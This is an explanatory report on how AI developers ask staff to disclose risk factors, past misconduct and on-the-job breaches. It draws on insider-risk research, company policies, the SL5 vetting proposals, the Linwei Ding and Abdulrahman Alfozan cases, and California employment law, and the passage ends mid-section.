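# Self-reporting of personal risks and past misconduct by staff at AI developers

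## What staff are asked to disclose, and why it matters

Companies that build advanced AI systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have to trust their staff with assets that competitors, criminals and foreign governments want. These outsiders could get the assets through an employee who is deep in debt or who has been offered money for information by a stranger. Self-reporting means that employees tell their employer about such circumstances and about their own breaches of the rules. Governments have long expected it of people who hold security clearances (official permission to see state secrets). AI developers are newer to it and researchers have hardly studied it there, so most of the evidence comes from fields that have used it for longer.

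An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. Some writers use the word only for people who have already betrayed their employer, but the neutral sense suits the subject of disclosure better because almost everyone asked to disclose has betrayed nobody. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the narrower sense, defining a human insider as someone who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". In the neutral sense, insider risk is the chance that an insider causes harm, whether by intent, under pressure or by carelessness. The US government's definition, from its National Insider Threat Task Force, likewise covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly" (quoted in Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*).

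### What an insider could take or damage

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US research organisation RAND, explains that anyone who copies the weights can run and adapt the model without further research. A thief could also retrain the model to remove its safety measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. However, thefts of other AI secrets have led to court cases, including that of a former Google engineer, described in *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

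A stolen training method, unlike stolen weights, does not give the thief a working model, and it is of little direct use to anyone without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. However, a well-equipped rival can use it in every model it trains from then on. Methods are also much harder to guard, because a valuable one may fit into a few sentences, whereas weights are files that a company can keep on a few secured servers. Participants in a 2025 workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that some of the most important ideas in the field could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Security software does not detect such conversations, so the company will often learn of one only if the employee involved reports it.

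The 20 experts consulted for the same study worried most about bribery, extortion, seduction, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in seemingly innocent conversation. The panel was small, and it rated how feasible attacks are rather than counting incidents. Still, each of these methods works through an employee who knows, or could come to suspect, that something is wrong.

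An insider can also do damage without stealing anything. Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release, and some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong cyberattack abilities, which the company used internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. A staff member could use such a model for a cyberattack or for work on a biological weapon. They could also sabotage the safeguards, for instance by corrupting the training data or tests that later models depend on, and this may be hard to detect. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats a press account of an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training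 by altering code. Details are scarce, but if the account is right, an intern's level of access was enough to sabotage training.

Technical defences do not yet close these gaps. Delaney and colleagues cite Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company said its security did not yet protect against sophisticated insiders. They propose that developers tell regulators, among other things, whether staff who believe someone is targeting them have a confidential channel to report it.

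### Three kinds of self-report

Employees might disclose anything from a family illness to a crime. A single rule for all of it would work badly, so it helps to separate risk factors, misconduct before hiring, and breaches on the job.

A risk factor is a circumstance that may expose a person to pressure but is not misconduct. Examples include debt and an unusually generous consulting offer from a stranger. Suppose a researcher's brother lives abroad, and officials there have begun to visit him and ask about her work. She has broken no rule, but her employer needs to know so that it can advise her, warn colleagues who may face the same treatment, and watch for further contact. Penalizing her would punish her for someone else's conduct and teach the next person in her position to keep quiet. If she hid the contact, the officials could threaten to reveal it to her employer, which would give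 them a second way to pressure her.

When an employee discloses a risk factor, a precaution can feel exactly like a penalty. If the company takes a researcher off the project that uses the model weights while it looks into the risk she disclosed, she loses the work she joined to do, whatever the company calls the decision. "No penalty" therefore has to mean that she gets no mark against her record and loses no pay, and that the company restricts her access only where the danger requires it and only for as long as the danger lasts.

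Disclosures can also concern misconduct from before the person was hired. Suppose an engineer kept a copy of a former employer's source code when he left, and said nothing about it when an AI developer hired him. The developer may have lost nothing, but it has to judge what the episode reveals about him. That depends on how long ago it happened, whether he did it again, and whether he gave a false answer during recruitment. A false answer can matter more than the original act because it deceives the present employer. Some consequence may be fair, possibly dismissal in a serious case, but an old and minor matter that he volunteers might warrant none.

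When staff breach a rule at work, prompt reporting matters most. Suppose a researcher copies unreleased training code to a personal laptop to work over the weekend, then loses the laptop. If the employer hears within the hour, it can cancel passwords and find out what was on the machine, but it can do much less if it hears in the next audit. Yet the employer cannot promise to overlook breaches, because the rule exists for a reason and a deliberate thief could use the same promise to avoid punishment. Many organisations therefore offer mitigation credit, which is lighter treatment for people who report their own misconduct, instead of a general pardon. Developers may also report breaches outside the company. Delaney and colleagues recommend that they tell regulators in confidence whenever staff violate security protocols, whether or not anyone has established malicious intent.

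The three kinds overlap in practice. An approach by a foreign official is at first only a risk factor. If company policy requires staff to report such approaches and an employee waits six months, the delay is itself a breach, and by then the employee may have answered a few questions that seemed harmless. An employer that wants late reports too has to decide in advance how it will treat the delay. Otherwise, the longer employees wait, the more reason they have to say nothing.

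Self-reporting also differs from raising a concern, which means reporting the conduct of a colleague or the company. The two can overlap, as when an engineer admits to a breach that she and her manager committed together. People who raise concerns mainly need protection from retaliation by those the report embarrasses. People who self-report give their employer evidence against themselves, and protection from retaliation does not settle what the employer may do with it. A company with a good channel for raising concerns therefore still has to decide how to handle self-reports.

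### The critical path to insider harm

Shaw and Sellers set out the best-known account of how an employee comes to harm an employer, the "critical path", in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, published in a CIA journal in 2015. They reviewed cases of espionage, leaking, sabotage and workplace violence and found the same four elements in roughly the same order.

The path starts with personal predispositions, such as a medical or psychiatric condition that affects judgment, difficulty getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with adverse interests. Personal, professional or financial stressors then act on these predispositions. Next come concerning behaviours, such as security violations, quarrels with colleagues or unreported foreign travel. Finally, the organisation responds poorly, by ignoring the signs, investigating them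 badly, or acting so harshly that it makes matters worse. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for spying on executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said his motive was the humiliating way security staff had treated him.

On this account, risk grows as the elements accumulate, but very few employees ever show all four, and a good intervention can keep even someone who does from causing harm. A self-report could prompt such an intervention at several points. If someone discloses a past violation or a compromising contact before hiring or soon after, the employer can take it into account when deciding what access to give. Disclosing stressors is perhaps the most promising, because they often carry no blame and an employer can do something about them. Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army convicted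 of espionage, later recalled that his mother had died suddenly and that his wife then fell ill with cancer and died after about three years. He did most of his spying during her illness. Nobody can know whether leave, counselling or a change of duties would have stopped him, but an employer can offer such help only if it knows of the need. At a later stage, an employee who admits to a breach also explains the reason for it, which is seldom clear from logs and audits.

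The employer's response to a self-report is also part of the path. An employer that meets a frank admission with an aggressive interview and summary dismissal supplies the fourth element itself. Failing to act also supplies it. After a violent episode involving Chelsea Manning, the US soldier who passed a large store of classified files to WikiLeaks, the Army took away her weapon but left her access to classified systems in place. An employer that does nothing about a worrying self-report because it wants to seem lenient would repeat that mistake.

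Disclosure during employment also matters because hiring checks cannot reveal a debt or a threat that arises three years later. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025, preprint) notes that most known insiders turned harmful after they had joined, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. Known cases may understate infiltration, since a trained agent is harder to catch.

The critical path describes past cases and does not predict what an individual will do. Shaw and Sellers call the science of determining security risks immature and its power to predict "not well established". In one study they cite, 78 per cent of insiders had been through at least one negative event at work, such as a poor performance review or a stressful environment, before they first communicated with a foreign government. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many ordinary employees have had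 similar experiences. In another study they cite, of attacks on critical computer systems, only 30 per cent of the attackers had significant earlier violations. The cases are also largely those of people who were caught, and people who gave few signs are less likely to be among them.

Serious harm by staff is rare, which makes it even harder to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of a company's 5,000 employees will one day do serious harm, and that a screening method picks out 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of everyone else. It would identify nine of the ten, along with about 250 people who would never do serious harm. A company that treated a disclosed debt or a foreign relative as a sign of guilt would constantly make this error, wrongly suspecting people who had been honest with it. A risk factor is better treated as a reason to offer help and, where necessary,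 take precautions.

The account also fits some threats better than others. Shaw and Sellers write mostly about troubled or aggrieved people, and the researcher with a brother abroad may be neither. The pressure on her comes from outside, and she might show no concerning behaviour before she gives in, so her employer may have no warning unless she reports the pressure herself. Yet Martin and Mercer think the insiders who could cause the most harm are those whom a capable outside power recruits and directs.

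### Why employees hold back

The facts an employer most wants staff to report are the ones most likely to make them lose their access or their job, and no choice of form or channel removes this difficulty. The same company offers help and passes judgment, and employees have to speak before they know which it will do. The stakes are unusually direct at an AI developer, because a researcher without access to the code and the models can hardly do research. Someone with a small debt loses little by mentioning it, while someone who has already passed something to a stranger may lose a career and face prosecution. Voluntary reports will therefore probably be disproportionately about minor matters, so a large number of them would be poor evidence that staff are reporting the serious ones.

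Someone who has decided to steal will not report the plan, but self-reporting can reach people who are under pressure, have made a mistake, or have taken a first step they regret. Whether they report depends largely on what they expect to happen next, and they will judge that more by what happened to the last colleague who came forward than by the written policy.

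## What AI developers ask of staff now

As of late 2026, little is public about AI developers' rules on self-reporting or what happened to employees who came forward. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on reporting misconduct or safety breaches, and a few documents from industry groups describe how developers might vet their staff more thoroughly. Companies usually keep their detailed conduct rules in internal handbooks, so a company may have a rule on self-reports even if its public policy doesn't mention them.

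### Published reporting policies

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can use it to raise worries about the safety of OpenAI's models or to report misconduct, which covers breaches of law or company policy and health and safety risks at work. Reports of misconduct can go to a manager, to the human resources, legal, compliance or security teams, or to an "Integrity Line" that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge each report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

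OpenAI seems to have written the policy for people who report others, but nothing in the wording excludes those who report themselves. If the researcher who lost a laptop with unreleased code on it tells the security team the same evening, OpenAI promises not to retaliate against her. It defines retaliation as adverse action taken because someone used the policy, or to discourage people from using it. Under that definition, the company may not punish her for reporting but may discipline her for copying the code. It does not promise her a lighter penalty for reporting herself. After establishing the facts, an investigator discusses them with human resources and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager, and the published procedure does not require any of them to count her promptness in her favour. They may still do so, possibly under internal guidance.

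Risk factors fit the policy less well. The researcher whose brother abroad has had visits from officials has seen no misconduct by a colleague, supplier or business partner, and she has no concern about a model. She could still use the channel, since OpenAI invites staff to speak up about anything that "feels off". However, the company lists "reducing your responsibilities" as an example of retaliation, and taking her off work with the model weights while it looks into the visits would reduce hers. OpenAI could reply that it acted because of the danger and not because she spoke up. She could not check this unless the company recorded its reason for the restriction and a date for reviewing it.

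The policy comes closest to requiring a self-report in its examples of misconduct. Under conflicts of interest, OpenAI lists "undisclosed activities, or relationships", which reads most naturally as making the secrecy the offence. An engineer who hides work advising a start-up would then commit misconduct, even if the same work might have been acceptable had the company known about it. This gives staff a good reason to disclose activities and relationships at the start, but OpenAI has published no terms for late disclosure.

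The policy also leaves open which relationships count. Most people would know to declare a paid directorship at a competitor, but they might not think to mention a cousin in a foreign ministry or a friend who keeps suggesting jobs abroad. OpenAI refers staff to its "Behavior Spec" and employee handbooks for the standards it expects, and these may settle the question. If they do not, careful employees will probably report too much, and nervous ones will probably leave out relationships they should declare.

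An employee could use OpenAI's Integrity Line to describe a situation anonymously and ask what would happen if they came forward. OpenAI says that it cannot identify anonymous reporters from the line's metadata, and that it can exchange messages with them while they remain anonymous. But the details of a breach often reveal who committed it, and the company cannot cancel the passwords of someone it cannot identify. OpenAI does not advertise the line for such questions, and an answer would reassure the employee only if the company committed to standing by it.

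Anthropic's published policy is narrower. AIWI, a group that follows whistleblowing in the AI industry, reviewed a version that covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's commitments on developing more capable models safely. Employees, board members and, apparently, outside research partners can report suspected breaches anonymously. Anthropic handles other misconduct, including violations of law, under policies it had not published when AIWI wrote. An engineer whose own mistake breached the RSP could presumably report it through this channel. Someone who wanted to disclose a debt, an approach from a stranger or a security lapse unrelated to the RSP would have to look to the unpublished internal policies, so outsiders cannot tell how Anthropic treats people who disclose such things.

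### Training against espionage

Developers also teach staff to recognise spies. According to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, in one scenario from OpenAI's training, an employee takes a child to a playground in San Francisco. A spy who also regularly brings a child there makes small talk and gradually asks about the employee's work. Other sessions cover offers of money, eavesdropping in cafés, and agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

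These scenarios match what experts fear most, according to the RAND study of algorithmic secrets, and there are precedents. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users who criticised the kingdom, in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Randy Watt, a security consultant quoted in the same report, said that outsiders may also look for personal secrets they can use to blackmail staff. Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, guessed that for every insider a company catches there are half a dozen more, but he offered no evidence.

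Most of the precautions in the report are meant to prevent exposure. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to fit privacy screens to their laptops on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Such precautions are not enough in the playground case, where a parent may chat with a friendly stranger for weeks before growing suspicious, and by then may have mentioned a project or a colleague's name. The company would want to hear about the stranger and everything the parent said. The report does not describe what OpenAI asks employees to do after such an encounter, or how it treats those who admit that they said too much.

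OpenAI illustrates the danger of seduction with a story about a US diplomat in Russia. Spies sent a blond woman to his hotel room with champagne, and when he turned her away they sent a redhead, and then a young man. Staff learn from this that spies are persistent, but not what would have happened to the diplomat if he had let the first visitor in and told his embassy the next morning. A true account of somebody who did that and kept his job would do more to encourage disclosure.

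### Staff who hold security clearances

OpenAI employees who do classified work for government customers have additional rules to follow. They need security clearances, which require them to report certain events in their own lives. OpenAI's undated job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a role that involves checking clearances, keeping records in government databases, briefing people when they join or leave a classified programme, and guiding them through "reportable events". Applicants need to know the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, the US rulebook for contractors that handle classified information, and the Security Executive Agent Directives, which set government-wide reporting duties, for instance on some foreign contacts and travel.

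Suppose a stranger at a conference offers two OpenAI engineers a generous consulting fee, and only one of them has a security clearance. The cleared engineer can check the offer against a government rule and discuss it with a specialist whose job is to explain that rule. The other engineer has company policy and the general reporting channels. He may get equally good advice from a manager or the security team, but he has to decide for himself whether the offer is worth mentioning.

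The cleared engineer may also have more to fear. The specialist has to judge when to involve OpenAI's lawyers, its security leadership or government security officials, so a disclosure made to a colleague can reach the government. The government decides who keeps a clearance, and OpenAI cannot promise how it will decide. OpenAI could, however, tell the other engineer in advance that reporting the offer will not count against him, although its public policy does not say this.

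This division depends on how the government classifies information and has little to do with the value of the company's own secrets. A researcher doesn't usually need a clearance to work with commercial model weights or a new training method. The people whose disclosures would matter most to an AI developer may therefore have no government reporting duty, while a colleague on a minor classified project has one.

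### Proposals for graduated vetting

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft of security requirements for the most capable models, proposes something close to a clearance system for private developers' own secrets. It does not describe how any developer works now. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from a 2024 RAND report for protection that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft likens such an operation to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It credits OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief with contributions, but notes that this does not imply their endorsement.

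The standard would sort staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Checks become deeper as access grows:

| | Lowest levels | Highest levels |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Baseline checks | Verified interviews with the person and with referees (SenL-4 and SenL-5) |
| Monitoring | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits (SenL-1 and SenL-2) | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems (SenL-5) |
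| Obligations | Standard non-disclosure agreement | Special protocols, and restrictions after leaving the job |
| Rescreening | Every 18 months (SenL-1) | Every 13 months (SenL-5) |
| Entry to areas where staff handle protected models | Only with a SenL-5 escort | Unescorted at SenL-5, but never fewer than two authorised people present |

The rescreening intervals come from the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, a web version of one of the standard's requirements. They differ little between the lowest and highest levels. Even at SenL-5, an employee who runs into debt a month after screening might not be asked about it for a year. The employer would also rescreen someone who moved to a more sensitive role or whose monitoring had turned up a warning sign. The page does not list self-reports as a reason to rescreen, but they may be covered in a separate document that contains the detailed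 vetting procedures and the criteria for judging people.

The interviews at the upper levels would at least give staff a regular occasion to mention a debt or an approach from abroad. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions and notice hesitation, which is harder with a form. But an employee in such an interview knows that the company is deciding whether to renew her access, so she has more reason to keep quiet than in an ordinary conversation with someone who has no say in the decision. A company that wants candour may need to offer both interviews and conversations of that kind.

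Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough for the threat they have in mind. They call the five levels the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, and they leave open whether developers will need the government's help. According to the SL5 Task Force, a formal partnership using government investigators would give the strongest assurance but might require new legal powers. Developers could adopt the sensitivity levels without the government, but the levels would work much better if the government shared what it knew, because a company can ask an engineer about her foreign contacts but generally cannot find out whether an intelligence service is interested in one of them.

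Partly because of this weakness, the draft relies on a rule that two authorised people, at least one of them with SenL-5 status, would have to approve any operation on protected model weights. This limits the damage an employee can do under pressure. It may also help the employee, who can truthfully tell a blackmailer that he cannot copy the weights alone. The rule does much less to protect ideas that people carry in their heads.

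Developers are some way from this standard. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's web page on the project, says that current best practice does not reach SL5. The project's organisers expect that, without a change of course, developers will automate AI research before reaching SL5.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives more modest advice. Its undated brief, *Foundational Security Practices*, recommends that firms give staff only the access they need, require two or more administrators for critical tasks, keep access records up to date, label sensitive information, and watch for unusual activity. It also recommends training in insider threats "to improve peer-to-peer accountability". This asks employees to look out for each other's conduct, which may lead some of them to raise concerns. The brief does not discuss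 how a firm should respond to an employee who reports a problem of their own.

Delaney and colleagues come closer, proposing that developers tell regulators whether staff have a confidential channel for reporting that they believe someone is targeting them. This disclosure would at least push a company to create a channel, but not to say how it will treat employees who have already made a mistake.

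### Linwei Ding at Google

Court cases are skewed evidence about self-reporting. If an employee reports an approach and the company deals with it, the matter never reaches a court, so the public record consists of people who did not come forward. The cases can still show what insiders kept back and whether they could at some point have disclosed it with little harm to themselves.

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the computing systems that train large AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese company. He visited it late that year and began to attend investor meetings, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in China. In December 2023,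 less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) reports that he stole more than 2,000 pages. On 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the judge threw out the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, during the months in question, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI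 trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors said Ding never told Google about his ties to either company, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. They also said that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge several times to make it look like he was at the office.

On these dates, the copying began shortly before the known job talks. If Ding had told Google about Rongshu in June 2022, he would have drawn attention to himself after several weeks of taking files. An offer of lighter treatment might have appealed to him then, when he had taken relatively little. But if he kept quiet, he could expect a senior post and later his own company, and he went to some trouble to deceive Google about where he was. He was probably never likely to report himself once the uploads had started.

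The intern is a more promising case for disclosure than Ding, having had much less to lose by owning up. Using Ding's badge to make him appear present almost certainly broke company rules, but this was minor compared with the theft, and the intern may have known nothing about the files. Admitting it could have alerted Google to the far more serious problem. Someone in that position may be more likely to come forward if the company has made clear that admitting a minor breach will not end their career.

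Without the espionage counts, the case concerns an engineer who stole from his employer while pursuing private business plans. Asking him about outside jobs and companies would have covered those plans, which a question about contact with foreign officials might have missed. OpenAI's rule against undisclosed activities is the right kind of rule. Google would still have depended on an honest answer, but a false one could have given it grounds to act as soon as it learned of either company, without first proving theft.

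### Files that move with staff between companies

Engineers often change jobs within the industry, and some former employers accuse them of taking confidential files. Mint mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over such claims, and a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought against an engineer who left for OpenAI. A claim in a civil suit is only one side's account, but the disputes show where a self-report could help.

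An engineer who changes jobs and then finds his old employer's documents on his own laptop takes a risk by telling either company. The old employer may sue him, and he may lose his new job. OpenAI lists using a former employer's confidential documents at OpenAI as misconduct, but the published wording does not make clear whether merely having kept them counts. The new employer has good reason to want to know early, before the material gets into its code and draws the company into the dispute. An employer could ask about such files when it makes an offer and explain how it will deal with an honest answer. At that point the new hire has not used the files in the new job or misled anyone there.

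### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The most recent case, against Abdulrahman Alfozan, is still before the court. He has pleaded not guilty, and the accounts of what he did are allegations. According to The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026), OpenAI hired Alfozan, a Saudi citizen with US permanent residence, in July 2025, and he worked on its product team. On 30 September 2026, the company's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a conference room that executives used. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television.

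The L.A. Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) describes how the company and prosecutors connected a listening device to Alfozan, an OpenAI employee. OpenAI said it had used its own AI product to help identify the employee responsible. According to the criminal complaint, Alfozan had asked a workplace tool where the leadership held its meetings, and a chatbot account associated with his wife contained questions about capturing audio and encrypting a memory card. The room had no camera when the device was placed there, but one installed after its discovery allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The Justice Department arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. Press accounts of the complaint do not mention the company interviewing him about the device before then.

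Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with espionage or theft of trade secrets. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that prosecutors have since alleged that they found dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI from September, some of which he had uploaded to an online storage service, along with transcripts he had made with AI. At a hearing in late November, a prosecutor said that one of the defendant's devices held 540 recordings and that his computer held trade-secret material.

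The case for a foreign plot looks weaker than officials first suggested. In October the director of national intelligence linked the arrest to foreign threats. But a week before the November hearing, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or a foreign government's agent. That is hard to reconcile with their statement about the material on his computer, unless they meant that they could not yet show he had taken it unlawfully. The judge had refused bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that at the November hearing he released Alfozan on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" at present. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

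Whether or not the charge is true, Alfozan also had connections abroad that an employer might have wanted to know about. A Saudi venture capital firm lists him as a partner. Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* describes an October filing in which prosecutors said that he exchanged frequent messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, and that this person repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. It is unclear from the press reports whether he had told OpenAI about either connection. He did say publicly, on a podcast, that he hoped to build up expertise in the United States and then return home.

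None of this is evidence of wrongdoing. Many engineers have influential friends in the country where they grew up, and his lawyer complained that the public had focused on his nationality. Although he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, there are signs that he meant to stay in the US. His lawyers pointed out in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November.

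If the charge is true, Alfozan would not have reported a recorder he had hidden himself. But an employee who receives repeated job offers from a member of a foreign ruling family has done nothing wrong, and could tell his employer about them without admitting to misconduct. Alfozan might still have had a strong reason not to mention his offers. According to the filing, when his contact asked when he would leave OpenAI, he answered that he would stay until his stock had vested. Telling the company about the offers could have revealed that he was thinking of leaving while a large sum was still at stake. Employees with no thought of harming the company can be in the same position, and an assurance that they will not be disciplined does not remove their fear of losing their shares.

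## What an employer may ask and what it can promise

An AI developer can learn about an employee's debts, foreign contacts or past offences by asking, by hiring an outside investigator, or by waiting for the employee to mention them. Employment and privacy laws restrict what the company can ask or investigate, but restrict it less when an employee volunteers information. The company cannot promise complete secrecy, because it may have to share some of what it hears with others. Most leading US developers have their headquarters in California, where the rules are stricter than in much of the country.

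### Questions under California law

Under California's Fair Chance Act, an employer with five or more staff may not ask about convictions, or take them into account, until it has made a conditional job offer. Before withdrawing the offer over a conviction, it has to weigh how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involves, and give the applicant at least five business days to respond. A developer could probably refuse someone a job with access to model weights over a recent conviction for stealing trade secrets, but it would struggle to justify a refusal over an old drink-driving conviction.

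If an applicant volunteers a conviction at a first interview, the company may not yet use it. If a recruiter asks too early and the applicant conceals a conviction, state regulations bar the company from holding the concealment against him later. Employers generally may not ask applicants about arrests that did not lead to a conviction, or use a record of such an arrest against an employee, but they may ask about an arrest if the person is awaiting trial. A company that copied the government's rule for clearance holders and required staff to report every arrest would probably exceed these limits.

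Debt is easier to ask about. California bars employers from using credit reports for most jobs, but it exempts jobs with access to trade secrets and similar confidential information, which would cover most AI researchers. A credit report shows missed card payments but not money owed to a friend or an illegal bookmaker, so the company would still depend on the employee to disclose some of the most worrying debts.

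The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids questions about disabilities before a job offer. After an offer, an employer may ask about health if it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. Once someone has started work, such questions must be job-related and necessary to the business. An annual form asking every engineer about depression would almost certainly fail that test, even though Shaw and Sellers list some psychiatric conditions among the predispositions on their critical path.

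Employers must keep the answers to permitted health questions in separate, confidential files. But a federal appeals court held in *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012) that this duty does not cover health information an employee volunteers when the employer has made no medical inquiry. A company that invites staff to disclose health problems would do well to promise the same confidentiality in its own policy.

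The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a lie detector test. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a polygraph if it reasonably suspects him and he had access to the property. It may not dismiss him merely for refusing. The government can test its own staff and some contractors' employees, but a private AI developer cannot introduce periodic polygraphs like those the CIA uses.

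Employees also have some protection for what they do in their own time. California employers may not control their staff's politics, and they generally may not demand access to personal social media accounts except when investigating misconduct. The state constitution's right to privacy also applies to private companies, so they need a good reason to ask an intrusive question. A company can easily justify asking about paid outside work, which may create a conflict of interest, but would find it much harder to justify asking whom an engineer is dating. It could instead ask staff to report anyone, including a romantic partner, who presses them for details of their work.

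Federal and state law forbid discrimination based on national origin, and federal immigration law restricts discrimination based on citizenship. Asking only Chinese-born staff about relatives abroad would expose the company to a lawsuit. Asking everyone in a sensitive role is safer, but the company has to be careful how it uses the answers. People born abroad will have more relatives abroad to report, and restricting everyone who has family in China could come close to excluding people of Chinese origin.

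In Europe, an employer needs a legal basis for recording any personal information about staff. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent rarely provides one, because employees are seldom free to refuse their employer. Private companies may record criminal convictions only where EU or national law authorises it. In Germany, works councils must approve staff questionnaires, and courts allow applicants to lie when asked a question the employer had no right to ask. The UK has kept similar data-protection rules, and its Rehabilitation of Offenders Act lets people applying for most jobs leave out convictions after a set period. A developer with offices in San Francisco, London and Munich therefore cannot simply use one questionnaire everywhere.

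### The dispute over outside investigators

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies to reports by outside investigators on a person's character, reputation and way of life. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an employer that commissions one must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get their written permission, and let them request a copy of the report.

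Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, argued that these duties in effect prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence. Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities counter economic espionage. He said that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

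If an investigator discovers that a candidate draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military, a copy of the report would show the candidate what the company knows. The candidate could warn whoever pays the salary, and a company that wants to avoid this may decide not to commission the check. But Lyons gives no example of a company that dropped a check for this reason. ICRAA also lifts the notice and permission requirements when an employer commissions a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing, and it generally lets investigators withhold the sources they used only for that report. It therefore obstructs routine checks much more than investigations of suspects. The obstruction of routine checks still matters, because a capable spy may give no grounds for suspicion.

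Lyons wants Congress to authorise technology companies to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, and to override conflicting state laws. Overriding ICRAA alone would not be enough, because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires an employer to give applicants a copy of a background report before rejecting them based on it.

Just Security proposes a narrower change, in which Congress would override only the procedural requirements that cause the problem, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. It also suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access, using the vetting help that NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum, offers AI companies. This would stop a report from alerting a spy, but neither the company nor the employee could easily tell whether the recommendation was based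 on a mistake.

The main reason to keep the law is that reports can contain mistakes. An investigator may confuse two researchers, especially when transliteration has made their names identical, and someone who never sees the report cannot correct it. Lyons himself says that researchers recruited into Chinese talent programmes often do not know that the Chinese government has contracted their sponsor. A report could record such a link accurately and still give a false impression of the researcher, who would need to see it to explain. Notice also helps with self-reporting, since people who know that a check is coming have a reason to mention an awkward connection first. Letting employers delay sending the copy while they investigate a specific threat might address much of Lyons' concern without allowing secret files on everybody.

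### Screening for contacts instead of nationality

Export law already provides a way to check for foreign influence without treating nationality as proof of it. When a company in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign employee, the government treats the release as an export to the employee's country, even if the technology never leaves the building. Defence contractors and chip makers have long managed this risk with technology control plans, which are written rules on who may see which technology.

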